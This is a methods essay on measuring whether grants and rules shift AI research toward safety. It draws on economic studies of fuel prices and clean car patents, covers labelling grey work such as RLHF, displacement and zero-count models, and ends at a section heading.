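# Measuring whether funding and policy shift AI research toward safety: study designs, data and label errors

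## The question and the car-patent study that serves as the model

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as tests for dangerous abilities or methods for detecting deception in a model. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on risk. Companies, universities and government institutes do both, sometimes in the same paper. The direction of research is how their output or effort is divided between the two, as distinct from its total amount. Governments and philanthropic funders have begun trying to change that direction by awarding grants for safety work, founding institutes, paying for computing time and writing rules that require developers to test what they build.

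The question is how much more AI safety research people do because a funder or government acts. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for AI, but economists have studied the same kind of question in other fields for decades. The closest model for an AI study comes from the car industry, where five economists measured whether fuel prices moved inventors away from the combustion engine and towards electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles.

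### Why money and papers can rise together for other reasons

Suppose a foundation doubles its yearly safety grants from $20 million to $40 million, and the yearly count of safety papers then rises from 1,000 to 1,500. If AI papers of every kind grew by 40 per cent over the same period, safety papers might have reached 1,400 anyway. The extra $20 million would then account for 100 papers at $200,000 each, rather than 500 at $40,000 each. Even that estimate depends on a guess about how many safety papers would have appeared if the foundation had not doubled its grants. Economists call this unobserved outcome the counterfactual.

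Growth of the whole field is the easiest of these problems to see. An alarming product release may prompt donors to give and researchers to change topic in the same month, so new papers appear after the money even though the money didn't cause them. Funders also tend to choose groups that are already expanding. Once a label attracts money, authors have a reason to apply it to work they were already doing. Studies can also underestimate an effect. If a government steps in because a field is shrinking, its programme can look useless even if it helped.

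In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, a draft of his study of American energy patents, Popp (1999) noted that government budgets for energy research rise and fall with energy prices. High prices also lead private inventors to work on energy technology, so a plain comparison of budgets with patents would attribute some of the effect of prices to the budgets. He therefore used only the part of federal spending that he could predict from the previous year's spending and the party that had held the presidency. The president's party is a debatable choice, since a new administration changes much besides research budgets. The tendency to patent inventions of any kind was also changing. Successful domestic applications in the United States fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, then rose to 59,032 by 1990, so Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents.

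Some of the progress that follows a policy or a price rise would have happened anyway. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) studied household appliances and associated rising energy prices with about a quarter to a half of the efficiency gains over two decades. A sizeable part of the rest appeared to have happened on its own.

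Economists have a handful of standard ways to stand in for the missing counterfactual, and some vocabulary goes with them:

- A panel is a set of data that follows the same labs, firms or researchers over several periods.
- A fixed effect is a term in a regression that absorbs everything about a unit that does not change over time. With one for each lab, the analyst compares a lab with itself in other years, and does not mistake a long-standing taste for safety work for a response to money.
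- An instrument is something that shifts the cause under study, such as funding, and affects the outcome by no other route. The analyst then uses only the part of the funding that the instrument moves.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a policy reaches with the change in a group that it does not reach. It rests on parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups would have moved alike without the policy.
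- Regression discontinuity compares units just above a cut-off with units just below it, for example applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one.
- An event study traces an outcome period by period before and after a dated event. The earlier periods show whether the groups were already drifting apart.

### Induced innovation and the first patent study

The theory behind the car study dates to 1932, when the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input becomes more expensive relative to others, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003) recounts how theorists formalised the idea in the 1960s and 1970s. One of them, Hans Binswanger, added that the response also depends on how productive the research is, so a high energy price prompts little innovation if nobody has a promising idea for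 saving energy. Economists could not test these ideas until computerised patent records provided data on what inventors were working on.

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994. American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, the years of the first oil crisis. An elasticity is the percentage change in output that goes with a 1 per cent change in a price, a budget or another cause. Across 11 technologies, Popp estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a 10 per cent rise in energy prices went with about 3.5 per cent more energy patenting.

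Popp assumed that inventors form their expectations from past prices, with each year's price given 0.829 times the weight of the following year's. On that weighting, the response to a lasting price rise is fairly quick, with half of the full effect arriving in a little under four years.

Popp also ran into a difficulty that a study of AI would share. Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. He attributes this to diminishing returns, because inventors had used up the easier ideas. To account for this, he included in the regression a measure of how useful existing knowledge was, based on how often later patents cited it. When he replaced that measure with a simple time trend, the estimated effect of energy prices was negative, which is hard to believe given the solar figures.

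The weak point of Popp's design is that it uses national totals. All inventors in a given year face much the same energy price, so the design can't separate the effect of the price from the effects of anything else that happened to the American economy in 1974 or 1979. To do that, a researcher needs units that face different prices in the same year.

### Sorting the car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, found such units in the car industry. They used a European Patent Office database that covers nearly all patents worldwide since the mid-1960s, and sorted car patents by the technology codes that patent offices attach to every application.

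Clean patents are those with codes for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles: electric propulsion with power supplied inside the vehicle, for instance, or regenerative braking, or fuel cells. One example is a power supply system for an electric vehicle that Yamaha Motor first filed in Japan in 1998. Dirty patents carry codes for the internal combustion engine and its parts, such as cylinders, pistons, ignition and starters. Some inventions in the dirty group make the combustion engine burn less fuel, electronic fuel injection being the typical case, and the study calls these grey. To pick out the grey codes, the economists combined a new classification from the European Patent Office with interviews with car engineers. Their main results leave grey patents inside the dirty group, and a further set of regressions separates them. (Research that plausibly serves both safety and capabilities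 poses the same problem in AI.)

Most patents are worth very little, so a raw count would mostly reflect low-value ones. Aghion and colleagues kept only triadic patents, which cover inventions the applicant sought to patent at all three major offices, in Europe, Japan and the United States. That left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents, compared with 213,668 clean and 762,708 dirty applications in the full database.

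The patents then had to be matched to their owners. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, describes how this was done. Spelling mistakes, name variants and subsidiaries had produced 20,916 different applicant names. A computer-generated dictionary and manual checks reduced these to 3,423 patent holders, for example by combining Ford Motor Company and its German subsidiary Ford Werke into one firm. About 2,400 of the holders are companies and the rest are individuals. The regressions follow 3,412 of the holders over the 20 years from 1986 to 2005, giving 68,240 observations.

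### A fuel price for each firm

The economists were interested in a carbon tax, but no country had a meaningful one on cars, so they used the pump price of fuel, including taxes, as a stand-in. Because oil trades on a world market, most of the differences in how fuel prices moved across countries came from national taxes.

A carmaker sells in many countries, however, and cares about prices in all of them. For each firm and year the study therefore takes a weighted average of (log) fuel prices in 25 countries:

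ln FP(i,t) = Σ w(i,c) · ln FP(c,t)

Here i is the firm, c is the country, t is the year, and Σ is the sum over countries. The weight w(i,c) is the firm's exposure to a country, or how strongly that country's prices affect it. Aghion and colleagues calculated it from the share of the firm's patents filed in that country between 1965 and 1985, adjusted for the size of the country's economy. They reasoned that a firm pays for patent protection where it expects to sell. Sales figures would be more direct, but small firms do not publish them by country. The two measures mostly agreed for the handful of large carmakers where the economists could compare them.

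Hitachi, a large maker of car parts, is an example of how the weights work. It made 90,381 patent filings in those years, about 70 per cent of them in Japan, 9 per cent in the United States and 4 per cent in Germany. After the adjustment for economic size, Japan has a weight of 68.8 per cent, the United States 23.9 per cent and Germany 2.7 per cent. If the American fuel price rises by 10 per cent and no other price moves, Hitachi's fuel price rises by about 2.3 per cent. For a firm with all its patents in the United States, it would rise by the full 10 per cent.

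The weights come from before 1986, so a firm cannot change its exposure by reacting to prices in the 1990s. The design compares firms that started out in different markets and tests whether their patenting diverged when fuel prices in those markets did. It resembles difference-in-differences, except that every firm is exposed to some degree. Whether these weighted shocks are as good as random is a separate question, which also applies to any study that uses this design for AI budgets or computing power.

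The estimate relies on modest movements in fuel prices. After each country's average and the movement common to all countries in each year are removed, the log fuel price has a standard deviation of 0.107, or about 11 per cent.

### The equation

In an average year a firm in the panel had 0.08 clean and 0.23 dirty patents. Most observations are zero, while the largest are 125 and 355. Ordinary regression handles such data badly, and one cannot take the logarithm of zero. The usual remedy is a Poisson model, which treats the expected count as an exponential and so never predicts a negative number. With the symbols slightly simplified, the equation for clean patents is:

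PAT(i,t) = η(i) · exp[ β1 ln FP(i,t−1) + β2 ln Kc(i,t−1) + β3 ln Kd(i,t−1) + β4 ln Sc(i,t−1) + β5 ln Sd(i,t−1) + controls(i,t) + T(t) ] + u(i,t)

PAT(i,t) is the number of clean patents that firm i applied for in year t. FP is the firm's own fuel price, lagged one year because research takes time. Kc and Kd are the firm's stocks of past clean and dirty patents. Each year a stock loses 20 per cent of its value and gains the new patents: K(i,t) = PAT(i,t) + 0.8 · K(i,t−1). Sc and Sd are the stocks of other firms' patents in the countries where the firm's inventors work, included to capture what those inventors learn from others around them. The controls include income per head, public spending on transport research and the strictness of emission rules. T(t) is a year effect, which removes shocks common to all firms. η(i) is the firm's fixed effect, and u(i,t) is the error. A second equation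 of the same form models dirty patents.

Each β is an elasticity because the explanatory variables enter the exponential as logarithms. If β1 is 0.97, a 10 per cent higher fuel price raises expected clean patents by about 9.7 per cent (1.1^0.97 ≈ 1.097).

The standard method for a Poisson panel with firm fixed effects assumes that an unexpected change in patenting in one year is unrelated to the explanatory variables in every other year. The patent stock violates this assumption because unexpected patents this year add to next year's stock. A known alternative estimates each firm's underlying tendency to patent from the years before the sample, but it works poorly for clean patents because so few existed then. Aghion and colleagues built an estimator that gets the same information from later years, and their main results rely on it.

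### Results and how firm they are

The main estimates, with standard errors in brackets, are these:

| A 1 per cent rise in ... | Per cent change in clean patents | Per cent change in dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | 0.970 (0.374) | −0.565 (0.146) |
| Firm's own past clean patents | 0.306 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.022) |
| Firm's own past dirty patents | 0.139 (0.017) | 0.557 (0.031) |
| Other firms' clean patents nearby | 0.268 (0.076) | −0.093 (0.048) |
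| Other firms' dirty patents nearby | −0.168 (0.085) | 0.151 (0.064) |
| Public research subsidies | −0.005 (0.025) | −0.006 (0.021) |

A 10 per cent higher fuel price is associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 5 to 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. For Hitachi, the 10 per cent rise in American prices would mean roughly 2 per cent more clean patents. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the clean elasticity is wide, from about 0.24 to 1.70, so the elasticity is very likely positive but its size is quite uncertain.

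The rows on past patents show path dependence, the tendency of past research of one kind to cause more research of that kind. A firm with a 10 per cent larger stock of dirty patents later files about 5.5 per cent more dirty patents but only 1.3 per cent more clean ones. Aghion and colleagues used their equations to project that, with fuel prices frozen at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean car patents would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. Overtaking it by 2020 would have taken a permanent 40 per cent rise in fuel prices. Path dependence keeps research on dirty technology going, but it also amplifies a push toward clean research once clean patents begin to accumulate. Popp (2019), in *Promoting Clean Energy Innovation*, cautions that existing studies do not separate firms that stay in a field because switching is costly from firms that stay because the field still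 offers better opportunities. Policy has a market failure to correct only in the first case.

Countries that raise fuel taxes may also care more about the climate, and that concern could explain the price result if it influenced inventors through other policies or buyers' tastes. The economists tested this explanation with electricity prices. General environmental concern should push fuel and electricity prices in the same direction, whereas expensive electricity makes electric cars less attractive. In the regressions, higher electricity prices were associated with fewer clean patents (an elasticity of about −1.0, significant only at the 10 per cent level), while the effect of fuel prices stayed positive. The price effect on the balance between clean and dirty patents also remained when the economists allowed for a separate shock to each country in each year.

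Other checks support the main results less well. Under the standard fixed-effect Poisson method, the clean elasticity falls to 0.19 with a standard error of 1.15, too imprecise to be evidence of an effect, and the dirty elasticity becomes an implausible −2.5. Only 1,121 of the 3,412 holders enter that regression for clean patents. There are good reasons to distrust the method here, but the headline figure for clean patents depends on replacing it. When the economists moved the start of the sample to 1991, their own estimator still gave a clean elasticity of 0.81, but the dirty one shrank to −0.24 and was no longer significant. The paper calls these results "quite comparable" to the main ones, which overstates the similarity for dirty patents.

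The estimates also depend on how patents are labelled. In the regressions that separate grey from purely dirty patents, the fuel-price elasticity is 0.85 for clean, 0.28 for grey (not significant) and −0.83 for purely dirty. Earlier work on American cars, which counted fuel-saving engines as clean, found an elasticity of around 0.4. Aghion and colleagues pooled their clean and grey estimates and got 0.4 to 0.6. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from whether fuel-saving engines counted as clean. Moving hybrid cars from clean to grey cut the clean elasticity from 0.85 to 0.57 and made it statistically insignificant. Counting all work on making models follow instructions as safety research, for example, would likely shift an AI study's estimates at least as much.

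The effect has the same direction at the level of whole industries. Ley, Stucki and Woerter used 30 years of data from 18 rich countries and found that 10 per cent higher energy prices over the previous five years were associated with 3.4 per cent more green innovations and a 4.8 per cent higher ratio of green to other innovations. The ratio rose by more than the number of green innovations, which implies that other innovations fell slightly.

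The car results give little reason to expect that pressure on AI developers would raise safety work and cut capabilities work by amounts like 0.97 and 0.57. The theory behind the car study assumes that clean and dirty cars are substitutes. When petrol becomes more expensive, some buyers switch to electric cars, the market for clean technology grows and research follows the market. The theory makes no clear prediction for grey inventions, because expensive fuel shrinks the market for combustion engines but also makes each litre saved more valuable. Safety and capabilities are not rival products, since a customer usually wants one system that is both capable and safe. The nearer comparison may be with another family of models that Aghion and colleagues discuss, in which energy-saving technology complements the other inputs. In those models, a higher energy price shifts research towards saving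 energy but may also reduce the total amount of research, so energy-saving research can rise or fall overall.

### The missing effect of subsidies

The last row of the table may matter most for AI safety, because grants are funders' main tool and no government puts a price on AI risk the way a fuel tax puts a price on driving. In the car study, public research funding shows no effect on clean patents. The estimate of −0.005 is also fairly precise. If its interval is taken at face value, doubling subsidies raised clean patents by no more than about 3 per cent.

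In the first draft of the study, *Carbon taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2010) predicted from their model that a subsidy for clean research, much like a pollution tax, should make firms more likely to develop clean technologies. The published paper found no such effect on clean patents, which it calls "surprising", and offers the explanation that most of the subsidies went to energy efficiency and little to radically clean technologies. If so, the effect should appear among grey patents, and it does. The subsidy elasticity for grey patents is 0.081 with a standard error of 0.034, while the estimates for clean and purely dirty patents are close to zero. A doubling of subsidies would be associated with nearly 6 per cent more grey patents.

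The data appendix of the 2012 version makes the explanation more convincing. The subsidy variable is a country's total public research spending on energy efficiency in transport, which includes electric and hybrid cars but also diesel engines, fuel additives and public transport systems. It excludes spending on hydrogen and fuel cells because those figures began only in 2004. The economists assigned these national totals to firms according to where their inventors worked, not what each firm received. A firm that received no public money therefore counts as heavily subsidised if its inventors worked in a country with a large programme.

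Timing may also explain the result, though the paper does not press the point. As written, the equation relates patents to subsidies in the same year. Popp, reviewing his own work on public energy research, reports that an extra $1 million yields one or two additional scientific publications, with lags of up to ten years, and that the path from public money to a patent may take more than a decade. A same-year regression would miss most of that effect. He adds that research subsidies increase the supply of a technology but do not create demand for it. He cites a study of solar patents from 13 European countries, in which public research money led to more private patenting when the country also guaranteed a price for solar power. If the same holds for AI, grants alone might do less than grants combined with rules that give developers a use for the results.

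*The impact of environmental policy on clean innovation* (2021), a paper from the International Monetary Fund, does report individually significant effects of research subsidies on clean-energy innovation, and finds that policy changes in general take effect within two to three years. The car study is therefore poor evidence that subsidies fail, but it does show that a broad budget line can increase a neighbouring kind of research without affecting the intended kind. A programme for "trustworthy AI" that mostly pays for more reliable products could produce the same pattern, and an evaluator who sorted research only into safety and everything else would report that the money did nothing.

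The car study also found no detectable effect of emission rules on clean patents (−0.008, with a standard error of 0.149), but its index of those rules covers limits on tailpipe pollutants, which a manufacturer can meet with a better combustion engine. *Policy-induced innovation in clean technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) used car patents from 2000 to 2016 and measured the strictness of fuel-economy and greenhouse-gas standards instead. It found that those standards were a robust driver of zero-emission technology and that fuel taxes also played a part. For both subsidies and rules, the effect disappeared when the measure did not match the policy's aim.

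### What a study of AI would have to replace

Aghion and colleagues could rely on four things that are missing or thin in AI.

| What the design needs | In the car study | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from outside the study | Patent offices attach technology codes to every application | No official class for safety research; the research team must label papers itself and will make errors |
| A price that varies across firms | Fuel prices in 25 countries, weighted by each firm's markets | No price on AI risk; grants, computing power and rules vary across labs, often because of what the labs were already doing |
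| A long record from before the policy | Filings from 1965–85 to fix exposure, then 20 years of outcomes | A young field, with few years of safety papers before the first large grants and rules |
| Many independent units | 3,412 patent holders; the top ten own 36 per cent of clean patents and 47 per cent of dirty ones | A few labs train the most capable systems |

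## Deciding exactly what effect to estimate

Suppose a lab publishes 200 papers in one year, 10 of them on safety, and 400 a few years later, 15 of them on safety. Its safety output has grown by 50 per cent, but the safety share of its output has fallen from 5 per cent to 3.75 per cent because its other papers more than doubled. A funder could present this lab as a success or a failure, so a research team should choose which outcome to measure before it sees the results.

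### Counts, shares and spending

The number of safety papers suits a funder who wants more safety knowledge, because any lab can use a published method no matter how many other papers its inventors wrote. The share of AI papers that are about safety suits someone who thinks danger grows with capabilities and wants safety work to keep pace. The ratio of safety to capabilities papers is similar to the share, but it leaves out work that is neither, such as using AI to study proteins.

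Both the share and the ratio depend on what labs choose to publish. If a company stops publishing its training methods to keep them from competitors, its safety share rises without any extra safety work. Shares are also erratic for small units. A researcher with one paper in a year has a safety share of 0 or 100 per cent, and a researcher with no papers has no share. One way to avoid this is to divide the outcome by something the policy cannot change, as *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) suggests. In AI, the measure could be safety papers per researcher employed in the year before the grants began.

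Spending and staff time respond sooner than papers do. Popp's work on public energy research found lags of up to ten years between money and publications, so an early count of papers could miss much of the effect. *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending* reports no sign that larger budgets produced fewer publications per dollar. But spending can rise without any extra research if the money only raises the salaries of people already doing it. Spending is also hard to observe by topic. Aghion and colleagues preferred patents partly because a carmaker's research budget is hard to divide by technology, and because smaller European firms and privately held American ones do not report a research budget.

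### Separate equations for safety and capabilities

Let β_S be the percentage change in safety papers that goes with 1 per cent more safety funding, and β_C the percentage change in capabilities papers. The ratio of safety to capabilities papers then changes by β_S − β_C per cent. If safety papers are a fraction s of output and everything else is capabilities work, the share changes by (1 − s)(β_S − β_C) per cent. A regression on the ratio or the share therefore shows only the difference between the two responses. A difference of 0.4 fits all of these cases:

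| β_S | β_C | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | More safety work, capabilities work unchanged |
| 0 | −0.4 | No extra safety work, less capabilities work |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | More of both |

The team can distinguish these cases by estimating two equations, one for each kind of paper, and can still calculate the ratio from them. Aghion and colleagues used separate equations for this reason. In their framework, research changes direction whenever the clean coefficient is larger than the dirty one, even if both are positive.

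The coefficient β_C is a cross-effect, which measures how one kind of research responds to a push on the other. It is negative when the two are substitutes, as with clean and dirty cars, and positive when they are complements, so that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. Electricity provides an example of complements. *Which Fossil Fuel Taxes Promote Innovation in Renewable Electricity Generation?* (Lazkano and Pham, 2019) used patents from 1963 to 2011 and estimated that a 10 per cent higher coal price reduced innovation in renewable energy by 3.6 per cent. Lazkano and Pham attribute this to wind and solar power needing backup that operators can switch on at will, which coal plants provide.

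Either sign is plausible in AI. If a lab has a fixed amount of computing power, safety experiments leave less of it for capabilities research, which makes the two kinds of work substitutes. But a reliable way to supervise AI agents could let a company sell agents it would otherwise have held back, making further capabilities research more profitable. A funder who wants more safety work would welcome a β_S of 0.6 in either case, but one who also wants capabilities to advance more slowly would need to know β_C.

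Measuring research in shares can make fields appear to compete when they don't. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, examined the patents of 12 American oil refiners. Annual patent counts in all seven technology groups were positively correlated, but when they converted the counts to shares, the correlation between alternative energy and refining was −0.70. Some of that negative correlation is arithmetic, because shares must add up to 100% and a rise in one forces a fall in others.

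Popp and Newell also ran regressions on patent counts for a wider set of 31 firms. Each extra energy patent was associated with roughly one fewer patent of another kind, although the result was statistically significant in only some versions. They found no clear effect among 13 car firms, but that sample was too small to support a firm conclusion. Among the refiners, the displaced patents seem to have been mostly for refining and oil drilling, which a climate policy might well aim to reduce. An AI team that finds safety work replacing other work should likewise check what it replaced, because a funder would view a drop in papers on training larger models very differently from a drop in papers on medical imaging.

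### Grey research

Some work belongs on both sides. A more efficient petrol engine burns less fuel per mile, but it also makes petrol cars cheaper to run, which helps to sell them. In the car study's theory, grey inventions such as this could therefore raise or lower total emissions. Aghion and colleagues cite figures showing that most of the improvement in engines between 1980 and 2004 went into power. The horsepower of passenger cars rose by 80 per cent, while their fuel efficiency rose by only 6.5 per cent.

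The fuel-price coefficient is 0.85 for clean patents (standard error 0.46) and 0.28 for grey patents (standard error 0.40), so the data can't clearly distinguish the two responses. The coefficient for purely dirty patents is −0.83, which is 1.1 below the grey coefficient. That gap is about two and a half times its standard error, if the two estimates are independent. Grey patents' response to fuel prices therefore looked more like that of clean patents than that of purely dirty ones, although the main results group grey patents with dirty ones.

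The economists split the firms' past patents in the same way, which changes the account of path dependence. The link from past dirty patents to later clean ones now appears only for the grey ones. A 10 per cent larger stock of grey patents went with 1.8 per cent more clean patents and 1.3 per cent fewer purely dirty ones. Grey research may have been a route from dirty to clean, but the evidence is thin, because the 1.8 per cent figure is significant only at the 10 per cent level and the patent stocks are highly correlated.

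Merging categories creates a further problem when their sizes change. If clean and grey patents form one group, its elasticity is roughly an average of the two, weighted by their numbers:

E = 0.85 · (clean share of the group) + 0.28 · (grey share of the group)

The pooled estimate in the car study rose from about 0.4 to 0.6 over the period only because clean patents made up a growing share of the group. Someone who saw just the pooled estimate might have concluded that inventors were becoming more sensitive to fuel prices.

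The obvious grey topic in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop RLHF to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It also made chatbots far more useful and became a standard step in building commercial models.

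Keyword searches for RLHF and closely related methods on arXiv, where many AI researchers post their papers, found 25 papers in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase in four years. A search for a broad set of safety phrases found 351 papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, an 11-fold increase. Keyword counts are rough, and some of the rise reflects the spread of the term itself. Even so, a topic this large can dominate any category that contains it.

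The invented figures below show how that could affect an evaluation in which a funder pays one group of labs for safety work and a similar group receives nothing.

| Papers per year | Funded labs: before | Funded labs: after | Other labs: before | Other labs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, without RLHF | 20 | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| RLHF | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Capabilities, without RLHF | 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

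If the team labels RLHF as capabilities work, the funded labs end with 30 safety papers and the unfunded labs with 24, so the grants appear to have raised safety research by 25 per cent. If it labels RLHF as safety work, the counts are 50 and 74, and the grants appear to have cut safety research by 32 per cent. The estimated effect on the ratio of safety to capabilities papers changes sign in the same way. The sign depends on how the team defines safety research, even when every paper is labelled correctly under that definition. The unfunded labs may have published more RLHF papers only because they had more chatbots to sell.

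Adding a third equation for grey papers avoids the problem. The results here would be 25 per cent more safety work, 60 per cent less RLHF and no change in capabilities, and readers could decide how much the RLHF papers matter. The team should also apply the same rule to every year. If it counted RLHF as safety until 2022 and as capabilities from then on, it would create an artificial drop in safety research, which could be mistaken for the effect of a policy introduced at about the same time. A finer rule might classify RLHF papers by their aim, for instance separating work on models that deceive their human raters from work on raising test scores.

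### Effects on grantees and effects on the field

A grant can increase safety work at the lab that receives it without increasing the total, if the extra work is offset by less safety work elsewhere or later. This is called displacement. For example, a funded lab may hire safety researchers away from a university, or write papers now that it would have written two years later anyway. Popp and Newell describe a climate model that assumes a fixed supply of research labour, so new energy research comes entirely at the expense of other research. The supply of experienced safety researchers may also be nearly fixed over a year or two.

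Displacement also distorts the comparison between funded and unfunded labs. Suppose two labs each publish 20 safety papers, and a grant then allows one to recruit from the other, so that they publish 26 and 14. A difference-in-differences estimate would be 6 − (−6) = 12 extra papers, even though the field has gained none. The same subtraction can also understate the benefit, if the comparison lab picks up a new method from the funded lab and publishes more as a result.

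Even without displacement, a large effect on the treated group can be a small effect on the field. The European Union's carbon market covers power stations and factories above certain sizes. In *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used those thresholds to compare regulated firms with similar firms whose plants were not covered. They estimated that the market raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2 per cent among 3,428 matched firms, and by 9.1 per cent across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms. Because these firms file only a small part of all patents, the increase came to less than 1 per cent of low-carbon patenting at the European Patent Office.

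All three figures describe the same policy, and anyone reporting its effect could truthfully cite any of them. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked for effects on 12,000 unregulated firms likely to sell technology to regulated firms or buy it from them. They found no convincing change in either direction, though they call these estimates only indicative. The regulated firms' patents for other technologies did not fall and may have risen slightly.

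If grantees write 10 per cent of all AI safety papers and a programme raises their output by 30 per cent, the field's output rises by 3 per cent, if nobody else's output changes. If everyone else writes 2 per cent less because some of their staff have moved to the grantees, the field's gain falls to 1.2 per cent. An estimate for the field therefore needs data on labs that never applied for a grant and some record of where the grantees' new staff came from.

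### Labs with no safety papers

Most labs and researchers publish no safety papers in most years, just as most firms in the car study filed no clean patents. A percentage change from zero is undefined, so a percentage effect can't measure a lab's move from no safety papers to its first, which funders care a lot about.

Many economists handle zero counts by adding one before taking the logarithm, log(1+y), and read the result as a percentage. Chen and Roth show that the result depends on the units. If a lab goes from no safety papers a year to one, log(1+y) rises by 0.69 when y is papers per year but by 0.08 when y is papers per month. For a lab that goes from 10 papers a year to 20, the increases are 0.65 and 0.37. Switching from years to months therefore changes the size of the effect and how much a newcomer counts relative to an established lab, even though the labs' output is the same.

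When the outcome is measured as log(1+y) or something similar, and a policy changes the share of units with any output, multiplying y by a large number a shifts the estimated effect by about log(a) times the change in that share. Chen and Roth show this with an experiment that gave jobseekers in South Africa certified test results to show employers. The experiment used a close relative of log(1+y), and the estimated effect was 0.201. When Chen and Roth multiplied the outcome by 100, the estimate rose to 0.453. The share of people with an outcome above zero had risen by 5.5 percentage points, and 0.055 × log(100) is 0.253, almost exactly the difference between the two estimates. Chen and Roth re-ran ten papers in this way, and in half of them the estimate changed by more than 100%.

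In the car data, the fuel-price coefficient was 0.14 when the outcome was log(1 + clean patents) − log(1 + dirty patents), but the Poisson equations with the same controls imply a gap of about 1.4 between the clean and dirty elasticities. For very small counts, log(1+y) is nearly equal to y, so the 0.14 is closer to a change in the number of patents per firm than to a percentage change.

The Poisson model avoids the dependence on units. For a policy that is either present or absent, a coefficient β means average output changes by a proportion of e^β − 1, whether the team counts papers per year or per month. One extra paper counts the same at a lab that had none as at a lab that had 50. Chen and Roth consider this reasonable for publications, where a zero is often due to timing. But a few very productive labs can largely determine the result.

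*fixest* (2026), which describes a software package for such regressions, includes an example with 108 researchers over ten years. The coefficient of articles on funding is 0.0056, so each extra unit of funding is associated with about 0.6 per cent more articles. This is not an elasticity, because funding enters the equation without a logarithm. It is also not evidence that funding leads researchers to publish more, since productive researchers attract more funding.

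Poisson estimates are reliable in large samples as long as the equation for the average is right, even if the counts do not follow a Poisson distribution, as Capponi and Qu (2025) explain in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*. The estimates are most precise only when the variance equals the mean. In the car panel, the variance of clean patents was about 19 times the mean, before allowing for differences between firms. On several financial datasets, including one of company patents, Capponi and Qu found alternatives that cut prediction errors by 50 to 90 per cent. Better predictions do not guarantee a better estimate of a policy's effect, but these results are a good reason to check a Poisson estimate against other models.

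Their warning about false zeros applies to AI. A company that does safety research but keeps it private has a recorded count of zero. If a new rule then makes it publish, every model described here will show an increase in research when only disclosure increased. Poisson models can also fail to reach a solution, and they need stronger assumptions when combined with instrumental variables (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). With a fixed effect for each lab, a lab that never publishes a safety paper also drops out, because the model fits it perfectly with an expected count of zero.

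Other models treat zeros separately. A hurdle model first estimates whether a lab publishes any safety papers, then how many it publishes if it does. A zero-inflated model assumes that some labs would never publish one, while others had none that year. *QuantileMix* (2026), the documentation of a statistics package, cautions that the coefficients of either part are not changes in the average count. Suppose 80 per cent of labs never do safety work and the rest average two papers a year, so the overall average is 0.4. If a programme lowers the share that never do safety work to 70 per cent and the rest still average two papers, the overall average rises by half to 0.6, although the coefficient for the number of papers is zero.

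Hurdle models can also mislead. If ten labs publish four safety papers each and a grant brings in ten new labs with one paper each, the average among publishing labs falls from 4 to 2.5, even though no lab has cut back. A Poisson regression for the total would show that output rose by a quarter, from 40 papers to 50, and a simple regression for whether a lab published any safety paper would show that the number of labs doing safety work doubled.

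## Building a panel of labs, firms and researchers

The panel for an AI study is a table with a row for each lab, company or researcher in each year. Its columns give the number of safety, capabilities and grey papers, the stock of earlier papers, staff size, and exposure to a grant programme or rule. Aghion and colleagues took most of their columns from one patent database. An AI team has to combine several sources, and seemingly minor choices, such as how to count a paper with authors from two labs, can more than double a lab's measured output.

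### Choosing the unit

The panel's unit should match the level at which the money or the rule varies. Testing rules apply to companies, most grants go to research groups, and fellowships go to individuals. A panel of individuals can be larger than a panel of labs, since only a few labs train the most capable systems. But a team that follows researchers needs all of their papers, including those unrelated to safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics (the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy) by 20,690 authors. Only 4,564 of them had two or more papers in the collection. The other 78 per cent appear once, so the collection can't show what they worked on before or afterwards.

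The team also needs to define what counts as one company. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took affiliations from the PDFs of conference papers, lists Microsoft Research Asia (612 papers) separately from Microsoft (407). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) treats Google and DeepMind as one organisation. Either approach can work if the team applies it to every year. If the team counts two labs separately until they merge and together afterwards, the surviving lab's output will jump in the year of the merger.

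### Finding papers, grants and patents

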